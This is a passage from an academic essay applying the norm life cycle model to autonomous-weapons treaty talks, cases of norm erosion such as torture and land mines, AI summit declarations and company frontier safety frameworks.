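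Campaigners who want rules before a weapon is in wide use also have few victims to show and no shock to exploit. In the 1970s, diplomats treated lasers as future weapons, and the subject seemed less urgent than napalm, which had already caused terrible injuries. Yet governments banned blinding lasers before armies had used them widely. Rosert and Sauer point out that blindness was familiar even though the weapon was new. People could easily imagine losing their sight, and gas had blinded soldiers in the First World War. A killing by an autonomous weapon, by contrast, may look much like any other killing by a drone.

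The lack of a shock may now be a weaker explanation. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports activists' claim that drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not yet widely. Using such drones can create the victims that a campaign needs, but it also makes armies reluctant to give up the weapon.

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, whose 2018 work Rosert and Sauer cite, argue that law will always lag behind and that researchers should watch the norms emerging from military practice. If officers get used to approving a machine's targets within seconds, this may become the accepted meaning of human control before any diplomat has defined the term. Behaviour would then come before persuasion, which is an unusual order for the life cycle. But to show that this practice had become a norm, a researcher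 would need evidence that armies regard it as proper, such as criticism of officers who depart from it.

### Geneva, November 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 parties. It has separate protocols for different weapons, the latest from 2003. Decisions require consensus, so any party can block them. Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that in October 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol that year.

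Halfway through the parties' meeting of 16 to 21 November, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, equal to about three-quarters of the number of parties (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, gives a similar figure of around 100.

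The conference did not launch treaty negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), by Magnus Løvold of the advocacy group Lex International, describes the final night's drafting. Under the draft at about 2 a.m., states would still "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by 3:30. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. Experts will report back in 2028.

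The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross committee that grew out of Dunant's campaign, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The Swiss assessment seems generous, since governments had already been discussing the subject for years and the new mandate preserves every party's veto.

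Russia was the most open opponent, blocking the agenda on the first day and keeping out observers, including the European Union. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Reuters also names Israel as an opponent. On 29 October, these three governments, Belarus and North Korea had cast the only votes against a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports 163 votes in favour and nine abstentions.

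Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey also resisted binding rules. The evidence against these four is weaker, because the diplomats were unnamed and none of the four voted against the October resolution. However, Britain had not joined the 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

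### Why 98 supporters did not start a cascade

If 98 states count as adopters, they are well over one third of the total, whether that is the convention's 128 parties or the UN's 193 members. This is consistent with the hypothesis, under which passing one third doesn't guarantee a cascade, but the number of adopters alone was clearly not enough to start one.

One explanation is that critical states are missing. The opponents include major developers of these weapons, and a ban without them would achieve little of its aim. Yet the mine treaty gained over 120 signatures without the United States, Russia or China. Britain and France fit this explanation better. Their support in 1997 may have helped the mine ban to spread, but this time Britain is resisting, and France has asked for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts. Rivalry probably makes the great powers' absence a bigger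 problem than it was for the mine ban, because an army can defend itself without mines more easily than it can face an enemy whose weapons react faster than its own.

The consensus rule explains the weak text of 21 November very well, because it gives defenders of the status quo the kind of procedural advantage Bloomfield described. Under the two-thirds rule available in the mine talks, 86 of 128 votes would have been enough. Rosert and Sauer had urged campaigners to press for majority voting inside the convention. But a veto over a treaty does not stop governments from adopting a norm. Women's suffrage spread in much the same way in Latin America, which had an intergovernmental commission on women from 1928, and in regions without one. Any of the 98 could renounce autonomous weapons now or negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for mines.

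Voluntary declarations on military AI offer a rough check on whether only the consensus rule is holding back a cascade, because no single state can veto them. At the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), around 60 states endorsed non-binding texts in The Hague in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. In A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending did so, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The texts differed, so the totals are not strictly comparable, but they do not suggest that a cascade would follow if the consensus rule were removed.

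The most convincing explanation is that governments can support talks without adopting the norm. The 60 governments that backed a mine ban in May 1997 knew what they would have to give up. The seven-state proposal in Geneva contained no specific prohibitions, and the October resolution called only for negotiations on "an instrument". Such support may commit a government to little. France and Germany both joined the October call for a strict mandate, but in Geneva France wanted its hybrid document and Germany an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. On this reading, the norm is still emerging, and nobody yet knows how many states have adopted it, because governments have not agreed on what adopting it would require. A treaty outside the convention, with definite prohibitions, would show how many of the 98 are willing to accept limits on their own weapons.

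## Internalization and reversal: whether adopted norms are kept

Internalization is the last stage of Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle, when a norm is so widely accepted that hardly anyone debates it. They give the examples of whether women should vote, whether slavery is useful and whether armies should spare medics. Political scientists tend to overlook these norms because they cause so little argument. Sociologists noticed more of them by asking why states with such different histories are so alike, for example in claiming sovereignty and giving rights to individuals.

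### How a choice becomes a habit

Writing a norm into statute can end daily argument over it, because officials then apply it as part of their job, whether or not they agree with it.

Professional training instils norms more deeply because it teaches people what to value as well as what to do. Medical schools train doctors to put life above everything else, while armies train soldiers to sacrifice it for certain goals. Finnemore and Sikkink expect that as governments hire more professionals, policy will reflect the values of those professions. They cite Peter Haas's study of the clean-up of the Mediterranean, in which ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists, which gave the norm paid defenders inside the state.

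Repetition can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. According to an older theory of European integration, officials who often worked together on technical tasks would become predictable to one another, then trust one another, and finally identify with one another. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that confidence-building measures between governments may work in the same way.

There is less evidence for internalization than for the cascade. Studies of economists at the World Bank and lawyers in the European Union suggest that professions influence policy, but not that a norm survives once following it becomes burdensome.

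### Norms that change as they spread

Finnemore and Sikkink write that completing the life cycle is "not an inevitable process", but they mean that some norms never reach a tipping point. They do not explain how states might lose a norm they have already internalized, so many later scholars call the model linear.

A related criticism is that the model treats a norm's meaning as fixed once states have adopted it. Wiener (2007), in *The Dual Quality of Norms and Governance beyond the State*, argues that norms are both stable and flexible. They guide behaviour for a time, but when diplomats agree on "human rights" abroad, people at home interpret the phrase through their own experience. The resulting disputes over norms, or contestation, cause conflict, but Wiener also considers them a condition of legitimacy, since democratic government requires that people can challenge the norms that bind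 them.

*Rethinking the life cycles of international norms* (Krook and True, 2012) traces two norms that all 189 UN member states accepted at a 1995 conference in Beijing. The first was that there should be more women among policymakers, and the second was that governments should consider how every policy affects women and men. More than 100 countries have since introduced quotas for female candidates or set up state offices for women. The UN had presented the two norms as complementary, but they developed separately, and people now often treat them as alternatives.

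Krook and True conclude that norms like these spread because they are vague, which lets each government interpret them to suit itself. This contradicts the hypothesis that clear norms do better, unless "better" refers to changing behaviour, where clarity may help even if vagueness attracts more signatures. Krook and True also observe that norms that spread quickly rarely achieve their aims.

### Disputes over application and over validity

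If people go on disputing every norm, a dispute does not by itself show that a norm is declining. In *Things We Lost in the Fire*, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) therefore distinguish two kinds of dispute. A dispute over application is about whether a norm fits a particular situation and what it requires there, and it usually makes the norm more precise. A dispute over validity is about whether the norm should bind anyone at all, and it tends to weaken the norm if it persists. They consider a norm stable as long as most actors comply and people still call a violation a violation.

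One of their cases is the responsibility to protect. After a cyclone struck Myanmar in 2008 and the military government refused foreign help, the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, invoked the norm. Other governments rejected this use of it, which clarified that the norm does not generally cover natural disasters. Hardly anyone denied that states have a duty to protect their people, and in 2009 a large majority in the UN General Assembly declined to renegotiate the norm.

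The ban on commercial whaling, by contrast, weakened. Commercial whaling had stopped by the end of the 1980s, partly because the United States threatened sanctions. The argument then moved from how to apply the ban to whether there should be one. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial hunting, which is consistent with Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's argument.

### Torture after 2001

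The ban on torture is a harder test because it was well established. The UN convention of 1984 allows no exceptions, and the United States helped to draft it. But after the attacks of 11 September 2001, American government lawyers argued that the Geneva Conventions did not apply to the war in Afghanistan, that "torture" had a very narrow meaning, and that the president could override the ban. The CIA held at least 119 prisoners in a secret programme, and some forty foreign governments cooperated.

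McKeown's *Norm regress* added the possibility of reversal to the life cycle. Norm regress is the weakening or loss of a norm that had been widely accepted. In McKeown's account, senior Bush administration officials were revisionists who challenged the norm against torture with much the same methods as the land mine campaigners, but presented a humanitarian issue as one of security. McKeown argues that the norm was in crisis within the United States, and that further torture by liberal states could endanger it everywhere.

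The political scientist Charli Carpenter, writing on the blog Duck of Minerva, doubted McKeown's evidence. Carpenter argued that it relied heavily on the American public's apathy, when the reaction of other states would be a better measure of an international norm. Carpenter also pointed out that a violation might damage the violator's moral authority and leave the norm intact.

In *Breaking the Ban?*, Schmidt and Sikkink (2019) examined those reactions. No state withdrew from the three main treaties against torture, and over forty more ratified the UN convention after 2000. Twenty-six countries formally objected to reservations that seemed to undermine the convention, though few had made such objections before. But states that had collaborated with the CIA programme appear to have abused human rights more afterwards. The norm therefore held up where domestic law was strong but weakened in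 some places where it was not.

Schmidt and Sikkink's study also complicates the distinction between contesting a norm's application and contesting its validity. The administration publicly insisted that it did not torture, so the dispute seemed to be only about what counted as torture. But it secretly claimed exceptions to a norm that permits none. Schmidt and Sikkink call this covert validity contestation, and nobody could have detected it from official speeches alone.

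García Iommi (2019), in *Norm internalisation revisited*, uses the torture case to revise the third stage. In the revised account, a norm is internalized when it is formally valid and the people concerned recognise it and accept it within their own cultures. They need not obey it automatically, and they continue to dispute it. García Iommi also adds a fourth stage, regress, which a norm may enter because it has become obsolete, changed, or been replaced by another. This account fits torture much better than one based on automatic compliance, since many governments that ratified the convention went on torturing.

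Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, respond to claims that several norms had died, including those against torture and mercenaries. They argue that norms survive even widespread violation because they belong to larger structures of norms that support them. When a norm does fade, it has usually become obsolete, or people have modified or replaced it. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because Percy and Sandholtz count a norm as dead only if it no longer exists in any form. A ban on torture could meet their definition of survival after being modified to permit an interrogator's methods, but it would then do little to protect a prisoner. They are still right to warn against judging a norm by a single decade of frequent violations.

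### Five states leave the land mine treaty

The treaty that followed the cascade of 1997 forbids anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving it, citing the threat from Russia. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, though the treaty does not provide for suspension.

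The ministers affirmed their commitment to humanitarian law and the protection of civilians, so they still recognised the reason for the ban. But they could hardly present their decision as a dispute over how to apply the ban, because a rule without exceptions leaves no room for reinterpretation. The political scientists Panke and Petersohn argue that this makes precise norms fragile. When circumstances change and the challengers are stronger than the defenders, a precise norm disappears because it cannot be adapted as a vague one can.

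The mine ban persists, with about 160 states still in the treaty. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay, so the Russian threat alone does not explain which states left. None of the five states that left became a party before 2003, four years after the treaty entered into force. They may have joined mainly to fit in with their allies and never internalized the norm, although they are also among the states with the most to fear from a Russian invasion.

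### More signatures, less about severe risk

One possible norm is that governments should identify and limit the most severe risks from advanced AI. Its treatment can be traced through four AI summit declarations made in just over two years.

| Summit | Endorsed by | US | Britain | China | On severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
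| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | Plan to agree on thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | No | No | Yes | Safety as a general aim |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, by voluntary means |

The governments were signing different texts, so the growing number of signatures does not show a norm cascade. The Seoul ministers came closest to a norm, because thresholds would have let others judge whether a government or company had crossed them. The New Delhi text had three times as many signatories as the Bletchley text, but it no longer included the warning of catastrophe. This fits the pattern Krook and True describe, in which a text gains supporters as it requires less of each.

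The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, so its objection was partly that the declaration was too weak. A count of non-signatories would not show this difference.

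In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) notes that Britain and the United States also renamed the safety institutes they had set up after Bletchley, and that many attendees thought the Paris meeting resembled a trade show. The institutes' work could continue even under new names. If Haas's findings about ecologists apply here, specialists inside the institutes could sustain a norm after their leaders have lost interest, provided governments continue to employ and listen to them.

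The philosopher Luciano Floridi warns that declarations on AI are multiplying without authority behind them. Chesterman's review gives some support to this. Hundreds of guides and frameworks now exist, but the UN found in 2024 that only seven states had joined all seven of the most important international initiatives, and a hundred or more had joined none. National rules have a similar weakness. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identifies 94 requirements worded as "must", most of them outside binding law. Of the 101 instruments it covers, only six are detailed regulations that put a statute into effect.

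A declaration without authority can still prepare the way for law. Some of what companies promised at the Seoul summit is now legally required.

### Whether companies fit the model

Finnemore and Sikkink wrote about states and mentioned campaigns against companies only in a footnote. Some of their model also applies to companies, which care about their reputations, copy one another and employ professionals whose training shapes their judgement. The one-third threshold is harder to apply because it is unclear which companies to count.

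A company that restrains itself may lose customers and investors to a rival that does not, so it is more like an army giving up a weapon than a country giving women the vote. But unlike states, companies are subject to governments, which can make them comply without changing what their executives believe.

In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy setting out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic had published the first such policy in September 2023, before the collective promise. Sixteen companies signed at the summit and four joined later. The signatories also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

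*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025. The other eight include all three Chinese signatories. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed separate domestic safety commitments in December 2024, but a survey of thirteen Chinese developers found that only three had published results of their risk evaluations.

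### Frameworks under pressure

Anthropic applied its framework in May 2025, when it could not clearly rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached a dangerous threshold. It released the model with stronger protections against theft and misuse. This is some evidence of commitment, because the company could have decided that the model was below the threshold, though the rule required precautions and did not stop the release.

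Google DeepMind broadened its framework in September 2025 to cover harmful manipulation and models that might resist human control. OpenAI had partly loosened its own framework that April, allowing itself to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's February 2026 revision dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Anthropic cited collective action problems, meaning that a company that pauses alone is at a disadvantage while its competitors continue. The same revision made Anthropic more open about its conduct by adding regular public reports on risk.

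The Seoul promise contains no exception for competition. Anthropic's argument would in effect add one, although it looks like a dispute over application because it leaves open that pausing would be right if everyone paused. Almost any company in a race could use such an exception, and it would apply exactly when the promise was supposed to matter. People who argued for torture in an emergency similarly accepted a general ban but wanted to suspend it in the cases for which it was written.

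### What has become law

Zhang and colleagues describe how parts of these voluntary frameworks have become binding:

| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | AI Act, with a code of practice published in July 2025 | Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026 |
| Framework | The Act requires providers to manage systemic risks; those that follow the code write a safety framework before release | Large developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it |
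| Reporting | Under the code, two days for the gravest disruption of critical infrastructure | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Room for choice | Companies may reject the code but must show compliance in another way | Companies largely set their own thresholds |

A New York law very similar to California's takes effect in January 2027. None of this is internalization, but law is one route to it, and staff whose job is to maintain a framework may come to see having one as normal.

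California's law makes it harder for a company to ignore its framework than to rewrite it. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after the law took effect. The legal duty to follow a framework then applied to the revised version.

### Learning or drift

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, suggest that safety standards in AI companies may be eroding without anyone deciding to abandon them. They take the idea from Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after seals in its booster rockets failed. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made it seem more acceptable. Although competent people followed the procedures, the safety standard weakened until those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that launching was unsafe.

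Barkett and colleagues see the same conditions in AI companies, which compete intensely, treat uneventful releases as proof of safety and largely check their own compliance. They admit that their argument is conceptual. Looser frameworks would be consistent with their account, but also with companies having learned which precautions were useful. To tell the two apart, they propose coding every revision of every framework. Revisions should follow new safety findings if companies are learning, and competitors' moves if standards are drifting.

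Nobody has yet done this, and the few revisions described here are mixed evidence. Google DeepMind's additions look like learning. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's retreat both refer to competition, but the companies published them, whereas the engineers in Vaughan's account hardly noticed that their standard had changed. The policy director of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had helped Anthropic develop its original policy, responded to Anthropic's change by warning that without clear thresholds danger could increase gradually and go unnoticed. By Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's test, such criticism is a sign that the norm still has some force, and it would be more worrying if another company dropped the promise and nobody commented.
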